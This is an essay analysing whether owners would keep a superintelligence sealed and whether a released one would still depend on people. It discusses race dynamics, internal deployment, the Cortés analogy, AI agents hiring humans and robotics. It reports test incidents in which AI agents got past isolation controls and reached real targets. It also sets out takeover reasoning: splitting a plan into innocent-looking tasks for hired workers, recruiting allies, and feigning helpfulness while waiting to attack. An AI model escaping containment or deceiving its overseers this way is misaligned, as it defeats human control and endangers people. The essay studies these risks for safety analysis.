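Examples like these are easy to find because something remarkable happened in each. Julius Martov, who led a rival group of Russian socialists, also came home from Switzerland by train through Germany, a month after Lenin. He never held power, and few people outside Russia have heard of him. Conquerors who had the help of local allies are also famous because they won, while many expeditions that failed are almost forgotten.

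Selective historical records can greatly mislead a reader. Suppose 1,000 rulers each come to depend on a capable servant, and ten of the servants take over. If history books describe all ten but only five of the other 990, two-thirds of the servants a reader learns about will have seized power, though only 1 percent of all the servants did. Collecting only examples of quiet and loyal prisoners would instead lead the reader to underestimate how often takeovers happen.

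A fairer test would start with a position and follow everyone who held it, as Dal Bó and colleagues did with Swedish candidates for office. For the Frankish mayors, that would include Grimoald, who tried to put his own family on the throne about a century before Pippin did. He had his son made king, but rival Franks captured and killed Grimoald.

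## Would the people in charge keep it sealed?

A sealed superintelligence wouldn't need to persuade or bargain with anyone if its owners were going to give it access anyway. They might connect it to the internet for ordinary business reasons before it asked for anything.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that developers won't keep an advanced AI sealed. *If Anyone Builds It* says that fifteen years ago, skeptics thought nobody would be foolish enough to let such an AI act freely. The book's website answers "They won't" when asked whether developers could keep AI in a box, and now calls the idea that companies might do so "rather quaint".

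### The competition argument

An AI that can read a customer's email and use the web is more useful to the customer than one that only answers questions, so a company can charge more for it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if one company kept its AI too constrained to act, a more reckless company's AI would control the future instead. The cautious company would have given up its profits without making the world safer.

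Suppose two companies, A and B, each own a superintelligence and must decide whether to keep it sealed. The table gives invented yearly profits in billions of dollars, with A's profit first.

| | B keeps its system sealed | B gives its system access |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its system sealed** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A gives its system access** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both give access, they compete away most of the extra income and have to pay for accidents, so each earns 2 instead of the 3 they would have earned if both had kept their systems sealed. But A earns more by giving access whatever B does. If B's system is sealed, A earns 5 instead of 3, and if B has given access, A earns 2 instead of 1. The same is true for B, so both end up giving access in what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

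The strength of this argument depends on how much a company would lose by sealing its system. A company that sold an assistant for booking travel and paying bills would have almost nothing left to sell, while one that sold mathematical proofs would lose much less, because its customers want only the finished answer.

### What would change the payoffs

A government could fine any company that gave a superintelligence access. In this example, a fine of more than $2 billion a year would be enough to deter A, because A never gains more than that by giving access.

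Liability could have the same effect without a ban. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, so that developers would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would get some protection. If access brought a 1 percent yearly chance of doing $300 billion of damage, the expected cost would be $3 billion a year, and A would keep its system sealed. But a company can't pay more than it has. If A were worth $50 billion, it would expect to lose at most $0.5 billion a year, and would give access. Liability therefore deters moderate accidents better than catastrophes, unless the law also makes companies buy enough insurance.

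The two companies could also each promise to keep their system sealed for as long as the other does. A company that breaks the promise earns 5 for one year and 2 in every later year, instead of 3 every year. If it values next year's profit at a fraction d of this year's, keeping the promise is better when d is more than (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or two-thirds. Most companies value next year's profit more highly than that. But the agreement fails if a year of access gives one company such a large lead that the other can never respond.

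It also fails if the companies can't tell whether anyone is cheating. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports a partial remedy proposed in September 2026 by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The leading AI companies would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for government measures that "shift incentives" and make monitoring easier, which roughly means changing the numbers in the table.

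Governments are in a race too. Rhodes (2026), in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, complains that industry and government tell the public they couldn't stop even if they wanted to, because of China. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary pauses by companies can change this. They expect rival states to threaten each other's most dangerous AI projects with sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. The threat would discourage states from racing, but it would give them little reason to seal what they had built, because a sealed system that designed weapons for its owner would still alarm rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that even a state that kept full control of a very capable AI would threaten its rivals' survival.

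Fear of a disaster could keep the systems sealed without any law or agreement. Suppose both companies believe that each system with access has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a disaster that would cost each company $300 billion, and that each would bear its loss in full. A then expects to lose $3 billion a year by giving its system access, which is more than it could gain. But if B thinks the chance is only 0.1 percent, it expects to lose $0.3 billion and goes ahead, exposing A to the risk as well. Aguirre thinks that everyone in the race believes they would be the best steward of the power it brings. A company that believes this will probably also think its own system is one of the safer ones.

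Fear does less to restrain a company that thinks the disaster will happen anyway. If A is 80 percent sure that B's system will cause it, A's own system adds only a fifth as much risk as before. A's expected cost falls to $0.6 billion, less than the $1 billion it would gain by following B, so A could act as an unafraid company would, even if it were very frightened.

### One holder out of ten

If enough people own a superintelligence, at least one of them is likely to give it access to the outside world, even without pressure from competitors. Suppose ten companies or governments each hold one, and each has a 5 percent chance per year of giving it access, independently of the others. The chance that all ten keep their systems sealed for a year is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so the chance that at least one gives access is about 40 percent. Over five years, that chance rises to 1 − 0.95^50,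 or about 92 percent.

A holder with a 5 percent chance each year of unsealing its system sounds fairly trustworthy, since it would keep the system sealed for twenty years on average. But ten holders would each need a yearly chance of about 0.2 percent to bring the risk that at least one unseals its system within five years down to 10 percent. Reducing the number of holders from ten to two would also lower the risk, but at 5 percent each, the five-year risk would still be 40 percent.

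The holders' decisions wouldn't be independent, because they would read the same news, hire from the same pool of people and watch each other. If all ten always made the same decision at the same time, the chance of any system getting access within five years would be about 23 percent, the same as with one holder. But if one system got access, the other nine would get it too.

A less extreme example is more realistic. Suppose one year in ten is bad, perhaps because of a war or a recession. Each holder has a 41 percent chance of giving access in a bad year and a 1 percent chance in any other year, so the average is still 5 percent. The chance that at least one holder gives access in a given year is then about 19 percent instead of 40, and over five years it is about 64 percent instead of 92. In a bad year, though, about four of the ten holders would probably give access in the same year.

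Competition creates a different kind of correlation, in which one holder's decision changes what the others do. If nine cautious holders each had a 50 percent chance of releasing theirs within a year of the first release, four or five would do so on average. This wouldn't make the first release more likely, but it would make it much harder to reverse. An early accident could instead frighten the other holders into tightening their seals.

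Nobody has measured the 5 percent. It could be much lower for a military laboratory than for a company with impatient investors. It would also depend on what the people in charge had seen the systems do.

### How developers treat the systems they have

Existing AI systems aren't superintelligences, but their developers have faced a milder version of the same choice, and most have given their systems access to the outside world. More than a billion people use AI, and many have connected it to their email, calendars and files. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that companies let their systems run code, and that smaller firms connect new models to every tool they can find as soon as possible.

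Even people who work on safety sometimes have good reasons to give an AI access to the outside world. The UK's AI Security Institute tests how well AI agents can hack, and it gave them internet access because a real attacker would have it. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real targets outside their task. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it had resumed most of its work.

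During an internal test of hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of its research systems and those of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it intended to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. It wrote that the stronger security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and that monitoring took about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

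On September 20, another agent in training, which was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, got limited access to the live internet and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI admitted that its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (quoted in IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The company stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1, its second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

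OpenAI then made isolation a rule. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported the change in October, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out its full approach in November. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the training environment so that engineers can find the gaps. A central system can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

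The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. In September, the monitoring system flagged the agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. A faster switch helps less if people spend most of that time deciding whether to use it.

These pauses are evidence against the simplest form of the competition argument, that no company would slow down alone. OpenAI gave up weeks of work on its best models, and no law required its rivals to do the same. But a company willing to pause for eleven days may not be willing to keep a superintelligence sealed, because that would mean giving up most of the product year after year.

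OpenAI's treatment of its model Astra suggests that the people in charge would not keep a superintelligence sealed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, made Astra the first model placed in the company's highest risk category for hacking. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and prepared to release the model. People outside the company were soon using it to read Napoleonic ciphers.

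### Models that stay inside the company

A company could keep its strongest systems for its own staff. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have been debating this, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Many no longer believe that their companies can safely release the strongest internal models. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

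According to 日本時事新聞, a model in OpenAI's system gains access when it moves from research to internal use, long before the public sees it. A model can therefore lose its isolation while it is still used only inside the company.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What it can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | No live internet | Isolation and monitoring |
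| Internal use | Employees, in their ordinary work | The internet, office messages, source code and internal systems | Training and tests for good behavior, automatic filters, monitoring |
| Public release | Individuals and organizations | A much wider range of tasks and settings | Training for good behavior, filters, investigations afterwards |

A model that can send messages and change source code isn't sealed, even if nobody outside the company can talk to it. OpenAI treats the move to internal use as a large change in risk. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

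Restricting a model to internal use keeps out customers who would deliberately misuse it and reduces the number of people it could persuade. But the remaining users are employees with passwords to the company's systems. If 5,000 of them used the model and one in 1,000 would do something seriously harmful on its behalf, there would be about five such people. The company might also give an internal model far more computing power than any customer would pay for. OpenAI, for example, had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics.

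A model's work may reach the outside world even if the model is kept inside the company. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's hundreds of mathematical manuscripts also came from an unreleased model. Software is a more direct route. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that by September Claude had written more than 90 percent of Anthropic's codebase and was speeding up the development of the next model. An AI in that position can influence its successors even if it has no customers.

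Competitive pressure also applies to models used only inside a company. A company that lets its best model help build the next one will probably move faster than one that keeps it isolated, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which a company is doing. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses "behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

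*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes requiring a temporary seal. A company would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model, and could then use that version only for safety tests during a fixed wait. The wait would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one version early, for instance to stop a model that was already causing damage.

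A delay required by law would slow competing companies about equally, so none would lose its place by being careful. But tests don't find everything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, but it had learned of the failures only because employees had been using the model. A company that follows this method has to give a model some access before it knows whether that access is safe.

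### People who take a model's side

The owners also have to deal with people who become attached to a system. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was a person. He arranged for a lawyer to talk to it, gave documents to a US senator's office and published his conversations with it. Google put him on leave and then fired him for breaking its confidentiality rules.

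Google hadn't built LaMDA to seek allies, and it was far less capable than today's models. Lemoine said that it had asked him for a lawyer, but most researchers thought it was only producing the kind of text that a person might write. Either way, an employee broke his employer's rules for its sake and lost his job. None of the persuasion experiments tested whether people would give up so much. But LaMDA got no new access as a result, and the many other employees who had talked to it presumably did nothing on its behalf.

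A much larger group defended GPT-4o, which had been the standard model in ChatGPT. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend or a partner. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying customers could have it back, and the company soon restored it. GPT-4o's warm and agreeable manner with millions of people was enough to prompt the protests, and there is no sign that it organized them.

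The victory lasted six months. During that time, several families sued OpenAI, alleging that the model had encouraged suicides or delusions. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, explaining that only about 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, though this was still hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, but the company didn't reverse its decision.

Carl Feynman's imaginary vigil on the lawn now looks like a reasonable forecast. But the users wanted to keep something they already had, and a system sealed since its first day would have no users to miss it. Its supporters would have to be gatekeepers or people who had benefited from its answers, such as patients who had taken a drug it designed. OpenAI's second decision shows that a company can outlast such pressure if it first gives people a substitute and waits for most of them to move on. That would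 be harder for an owner whose hospitals had come to depend on an oracle.

### The dispute over handing over decisions

In November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to a superintelligence. During the dispute, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that there was a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason from examples like self-driving cars. If the statistics show that the machine is safer than a human driver, people have a strong reason to stop driving, and the same might be true of medicine or disaster prevention.

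Mills also collected remarks Amodei had made over several years. In February, Amodei said that where lives or safety were at stake, people would "really want to turn it over" to AI, though society would need time to adapt. He also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. An old slide about the company's product vision, which came out in a lawsuit, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

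Anthropic's rivals disagreed, without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

Amodei denied that he wanted people to surrender their free will and said "it's absurd to suggest that I do", but Axios stood by its report. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He distinguished between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole program.

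Amodei then accused his rivals of hypocrisy, saying that they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). This is hard to dispute, since Altman's company gives its models access to email, code and the internet, as Amodei's does. Wang also coauthored *Superintelligence Strategy*, which described voluntary pauses as unable to stop the race. All three men can sincerely oppose a handover and still sell systems that do more and more without people.

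Public statements are weak evidence of what these companies would do with a superintelligence. Amodei denied wanting to hand control to AI only a week after Anthropic first sold shares to the public, and Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, points out that handing over control is extremely unpopular with voters. Any chief executive would have denied wanting it under those conditions. The reports of opinion inside Anthropic come from unnamed people.

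Private opinion may matter more, though it is harder to measure. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes someone at a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule over people. He said this wasn't his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, and it was much better than everyone dying. According to Williams, Teslo estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports a handover to AI. The estimate is one person's impression after three weeks in San Francisco, so it shouldn't carry much weight.

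Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks that resignation is more common than enthusiasm. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), he gives that name to the expectation that AI will take over the running of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." People who believe this don't need a clever AI to persuade them to give it access. Company A reasoned in the same way in the payoff example, when it gave access because it was sure that B would cause the disaster anyway.

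People could also hand over authority to a superintelligence without unsealing it. A government could limit the system to a text terminal and promise to carry out every recommendation it made, which would give it enormous authority without a network connection. Conversely, a company could give its system access to thousands of computers and still keep the important decisions for people. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is clear in such extreme cases, but harder to draw when the task is to run a hospital or plan a budget.

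None of the executives proposed keeping a superintelligence sealed. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people, but they also say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that the companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan. The only better alternative Mowshowitz knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

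## Once released, would it still need people?

If its owners connected a superintelligence to the internet, it would no longer need a gatekeeper to act for it, but its computers would still need electricity, and people run the power stations. If the grid fails, a large data center usually has enough diesel for a day or two, and then somebody has to deliver more. Technicians replace broken servers. New chips come from a small number of factories, which buy their machines, gases and silicon from other companies that also rely on human workers.

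Once released, a system would no longer depend on particular gatekeepers, but it would still need somebody to do each job. If one company refused to sell it chips, or one technician quit, it could look for another. No single worker would have much power over it, by Emerson's rule that power comes from the other side's dependence. People together would have a great deal of power over it, but only if they could tell which work was for the system and agree to stop doing it.

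### The physicist and the bomb

Timothy Lee doubts that an AI could win people's loyalty through text, and he thinks its need for people would rule out a quick takeover. In his 2023 article for Understanding AI, he gives the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who realized that nuclear fission could power a new kind of bomb. Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it. The project that followed employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars, and when the bombs were ready in 1945, President Truman decided how to use them. Lee expects that a superintelligence with an idea for a weapon would need the same kind of help and would struggle to keep control of the weapon afterward.

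The comparison works well for weapons that need heavy industry, since nobody could have enriched uranium in the 1940s by tricking a few people. It works less well for a virus. Lee accepts that an AI might conceivably trick someone into making one in an existing laboratory.

Lee also imagines sending a modern person back 100,000 years to live near a tribe of Neanderthals. Even an expert on modern weapons would probably starve or be killed by the Neanderthals before he could make a gun. Lee attributes this to human power coming from large societies of specialists, whose tools depend on other people's tools. This is a good argument about a mind that has to start from nothing, but a released superintelligence would start in a society that already makes guns, chips and medicines and sells many of them to strangers, so it could buy many things that the time traveler would have to make.

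Lee's most direct argument is that even if an AI could design a virus that killed everyone, using it would kill the people who keep the AI's data centers running. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, he writes, the internet would quickly stop working, and so would any superintelligence connected to it. Robots couldn't take over the work, because in 2023 few if any could fix an overhead power line or replace a failing server, and people had to repair the robots too. Lee concludes that any takeover would be a "gradual, multi-decade process" and that people would have plenty of time to change course.

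He proposes that people keep firm control of the physical world. He would take the computers that run power plants and pipelines off the internet and put them on separate networks, controlled by workers on site. He would also keep people in charge of weapons and be cautious about introducing self-driving cars, humanoid robots and military drones.

Lee found some reassurance in the record of past attacks. He asked a security expert for the most important hacks of physical facilities in the previous 15 years, and the expert named three. In one, in 2015, hackers cut power to about 200,000 people in Ukraine, but utility workers restored it within a few hours by bypassing the computers. Lee thinks such attacks would still be a nuisance if they became 100 times as common and 10 times as damaging. That seems to understate the harm. There would be 20 attacks a year instead of three in 15 years, and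 one like the Ukrainian attack might leave two million people without power. Some hospital patients would die, though humanity would easily survive.

Lee reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. He still thinks a rogue AI would start with far fewer material resources than governments and large companies, whereas a chess program starts with as many pieces as its opponent. Enrico Fermi, Szilard and Alan Turing all helped to win a war, but none of them gained much political power from it.

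He also added a new argument, that people would have AI systems of their own. Someone who copies a chess program's moves has about an even chance of beating it. Lee therefore asks whether the best AI would be dramatically smarter than people advised by the second-best, and he expects rival laboratories to catch up with any leader within a few months. If they do, his argument is a strong reply to the fear that a single AI would outwit everyone. The argument also depends on the second-best AI giving honest advice and on people following it.

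### Buying power

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans models an AI that has to use up resources to gain power. The AI wants only to make paperclips, a standard example of a harmless goal that could turn dangerous. It lives in a "jungle" economy, where anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. People range in strength from 0 to 1, and the AI starts at 0 and owns nothing.

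Reaching a strength of s costs c(s) in resources, and each further increase in strength costs at least as much as the one before. An AI with strength y can take everything that people weaker than y own, so it ends up with

(everything owned by people weaker than y) − c(y).

If each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses, the AI will have an incentive to keep getting stronger until it can overpower everyone and owns everything.

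But the AI must already have the resources for each step before taking it. Suppose people own 100 units in total, spread evenly from the weakest (s = 0) to the strongest (s = 1), and reaching strength s requires c(s) = 2 + 50s² units. Becoming stronger than everyone requires 52 units and brings in 100, but an AI with nothing lacks the first 2, so it never begins. If somebody gives it 3 units, it can reach a strength of 0.14 and take about 14 units from the weakest people. With those it can reach 0.55 and take about 41 more, which is enough to overtake everyone else.

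Gans concludes that an AI that starts with nothing can gain resources only if c(0) = 0, meaning that it can take from the weakest person without using any resources. He notes that philosophers usually assume it would get its first resources by persuading people or trading with them. A sealed system would have to get them from its gatekeepers, but the first step would be much easier for a released one, because it could offer its work to millions of people online or cheat some of them. The difficulty of getting started is therefore a good reason to keep a system sealed, but it wouldn't protect people much after release.

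Gans's main conclusion is that the paperclip AI might choose not to seek power at all. He assumes that an AI can improve at something only by switching on another AI that specializes in it. To become stronger, the paperclip AI would have to switch on an AI whose goal was power. That AI would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI and would take its resources along with everyone else's. The paperclip AI foresees this and leaves the other one switched off, for the same reason that people might hesitate to switch on the paperclip AI. It still uses AI systems that do research, since they don't become strong enough to take its resources. It then gets all its resources through voluntary trade, and people are no worse off than if it didn't exist.

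Gans's argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that an AI must create a specialist to gain power. But a person can learn to negotiate or shoot without creating a second person who cares about nothing else. Gans accepts that the danger returns if an AI can learn to gain power while keeping its original goals, and he says his paper can't settle whether it could. The argument also gives the AI no reason to avoid hiring people, who have their own goals but don't become stronger than their employer by, for example, delivering a package.

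### People for hire

A reader of Understanding AI objected to Lee's review, arguing that an AI's followers and the people it paid would build what it wanted. AI agents have since begun to hire people, though so far only for very small jobs.

A website called RentAHuman opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could pay people to do physical tasks. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles. Semafor describes an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a job in Porto that paid someone €9 to walk slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and film it. The listing gave no reason, and the worker didn't need one to do the job, whether a person or an AI had posted it.

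Most of the employers still seem to be people. A Hungarian artist paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." Pérez Colomé also cites a study of 779 listings, 87 percent of which were labeled "human".

These labels are unreliable, however. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 listings and found that 99 had come through channels built for software, yet the site labeled all of them as human. A person can use those channels too, and an AI can use the ordinary website, so the true share of AI employers could be higher or lower than either study suggests.

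Willing workers are plentiful. The 303 listings drew 50,953 applications, and the median pay was $25 per worker. At that price, $1 million would pay for 40,000 tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that the workers see only a description of the task, not its purpose.

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), the legal scholar Joshua Krook compares an AI that hires people to the planner in a heist film, who tells each team member only what they need to know. A courier who doesn't know that a parcel is part of a crime has no criminal intent, and the law doesn't treat an AI as capable of intent. Krook proposes holding users and hired workers responsible for commonly known risks even if they meant no harm, which would give the courier a reason to ask what the parcel was for.

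Dividing a plan into innocent-looking tasks hides its purpose, but it also brings in more people who might notice something. If each worker has a 1 percent chance of becoming suspicious and alerting the police, a plan with 20 workers has about an 82 percent chance of going unreported. With 200 workers, the chance falls to about 13 percent. Hiring strangers therefore suits a small plan much better than one the size of the Manhattan Project.

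The company Andon Labs has tested AI agents as long-term employers. It leased a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Like the gift in the paperclip example, this supplied the agent's first resources, though in a friendly setting. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. But Fortune (2026) reports that the two full-time workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. When Luna recommended dismissing a worker, people at the company reviewed the recommendation before carrying it out.

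The agents have also made mistakes that someone with a body would probably avoid. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of its café in Stockholm, where the agent in charge ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. A superintelligence would presumably avoid such mistakes, but it would still need somebody to sign the lease. Andon Labs could also stop Luna from operating by canceling the card.

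### Cortés and his allies

Gans assumes that nobody in his jungle can form an alliance, but people could unite against an AI, and an AI could find allies among people who were already fighting each other. In the 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that an AI wouldn't have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. His best-known example is Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, two years later.

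Kokotajlo thinks people misunderstand such conquests when they compare the sizes of the two sides at the start. In his account, a conqueror persuades people to obey him, wins a small fight, gains allies and uses them in the next fight. According to a comment in the discussion of the talk, 98 percent of Cortés's army was native.

Historians and archaeologists also stress the role of Cortés's native allies. *Native conquistadors* (2021), an essay by the archaeologist David Carballo published by Oxford University Press, says the conquest would have been impossible without them. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, whose state had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They fought Cortés when he arrived, then joined him and provided tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food and a safe place to retreat to. He badly needed that refuge in the summer of 1520, when the Aztecs drove him out of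 Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men. If the Tlaxcaltecs had turned on the survivors, the expedition would almost certainly have ended there.

Disease helped him too. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan a few months later and killed many of its defenders, including the new emperor, while most of the Spaniards were immune. Nobody can say whether Cortés would have won without the epidemic. Another of Kokotajlo's examples, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, avoids this problem. Between 1506 and 1513 he captured ports around the Indian Ocean, where people had lived with the same diseases as Europeans for centuries. But he mostly took places he could hold from the sea with warships, which is a smaller achievement than overthrowing an empire.

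Cortés's native allies had their own aims. Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, by the historian Matthew Restall, describes the conquest as "in many respects a civil war between natives". The Tlaxcaltecs wanted to defeat their old enemy and did, but they misjudged what would follow. Carballo explains that a victorious state in Mexico usually demanded taxes and left its subjects' politics and religion alone, so native allies expected something similar from the Spaniards. Spain imposed much more direct rule, although the Tlaxcaltecs negotiated some self-government for the rest of the century.

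A company or government might make the same mistake with a superintelligence that offered to help it against a rival. It could defeat the rival but misjudge what the superintelligence planned to do afterward. But Cortés had some advantages that a released AI might lack. He could fight with his own hands, and more ships kept arriving from the Spanish colonies. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a larger force to arrest him, and Cortés defeated it and recruited most of its soldiers.

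The Spaniards still needed native people after the conquest. They governed through local lords and lived on native labor and taxes. Cortés's success is therefore good evidence that a newcomer can depend on people for nearly all its strength and still end up ruling them, but it doesn't show whether a newcomer could manage without them.

### Robots and power lines

To manage without people, a superintelligence would need machines that could do their work. Robots have improved a lot since Lee wrote in 2023. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which tested how well general-purpose language models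 could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes.

Both are a long way from maintaining a power grid. A robot that drops a car part can often pick it up, but a mistake near a high-voltage line can destroy the robot and the equipment. If a repair takes 50 steps, each with a 96 percent chance of success and no second try, it succeeds only 13 percent of the time. A simulated robot's joints also never wear out. After a storm, a repair crew has to climb, improvise and deal with damage nobody has seen before, whereas a production line is dry and well lit, and the same parts arrive every day.

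Developers are still collecting examples of such work from people. *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a lab that does free plumbing, heating and electrical repairs so it can record them with wearable sensors and train robots on the video.

Keeping the superintelligence running would also take more than repairs. Power plants need fuel. The largest transformers weigh hundreds of tons, and a factory can take years to deliver one. The robots would need spare parts of their own, from factories with machines that also break. If keeping the power, the chips and the robots going took 1,000 kinds of job and robots could do 990 of them, leaving the other ten undone could eventually stop everything, unless the superintelligence found a way around them.

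But a superintelligence wouldn't have to keep the whole grid running. It could retreat to one data center with solar panels and a warehouse of spare parts. If 5 percent of its working computers failed each year and nothing replaced them, about 60 percent would still work after ten years. The cooling pumps would probably need attention much sooner, but maintaining them is a far smaller task for robots than running a continent's electricity supply. To last for centuries, it would need to make new chips, which is perhaps the hardest manufacturing that people do.

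People may build the robots for it anyway. Companies want machines that can do repairs, and the automated firms that Patel expects would buy them too. If there were 100,000 capable robots and their number doubled every year, there would be about 100 million after ten years. Nobody knows whether production could grow that fast, but Lee's estimate of several decades now looks weaker than the rest of his argument.

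### Harm and survival

A superintelligence might be able to do enormous harm many years before it could survive without people. Lee's argument about data centers is mainly about survival, since he already grants the AI a deadly virus. He shows that an AI that used the virus too early would also destroy itself.

That is a good reason for the AI not to do it, but only if it wants to go on existing and correctly understands how much it needs people. A system that overestimated what its robots could do might go ahead and fail a month later, too late to prevent the harm. Lee himself expects terrorists and criminals to have obedient AI systems, and those systems might not care about their own survival.

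Lee's points about Szilard and the difficulty of finding helpers are relevant to harm. They apply most strongly to a weapon that needs thousands of workers, and least to one that a few people in a laboratory could make without knowing what it is. Even in the laboratory case, the AI would have to get the design right, and the low success rate of new protein designs suggests that this might take many experiments.

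A superintelligence that couldn't survive without people could still threaten them if it could do great harm. Another of Lee's readers suggested that it could make demands by threatening to cut off water or electricity, even if it owned neither. People could threaten to cut its power in return, and both sides would have a lot to lose. Lee's separate networks would help people here, and so would workers who could restore power without the computers, as the Ukrainians did.

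A patient system might prefer to make no threats. Suppose that attacking people now would give it a 1 percent chance of keeping its machines running afterward, and that attacking in ten years, when there are more robots, would give it a 90 percent chance. If it cares only about survival, waiting is better unless the chance that people discover its plans and stop it in the meantime is above about 99 percent. Lee's caution about robots would help by keeping the chance of a successful later attack low. But during those ten years the system would have a strong reason to be helpful, and its helpfulness would make people more willing to build robots for it to run.
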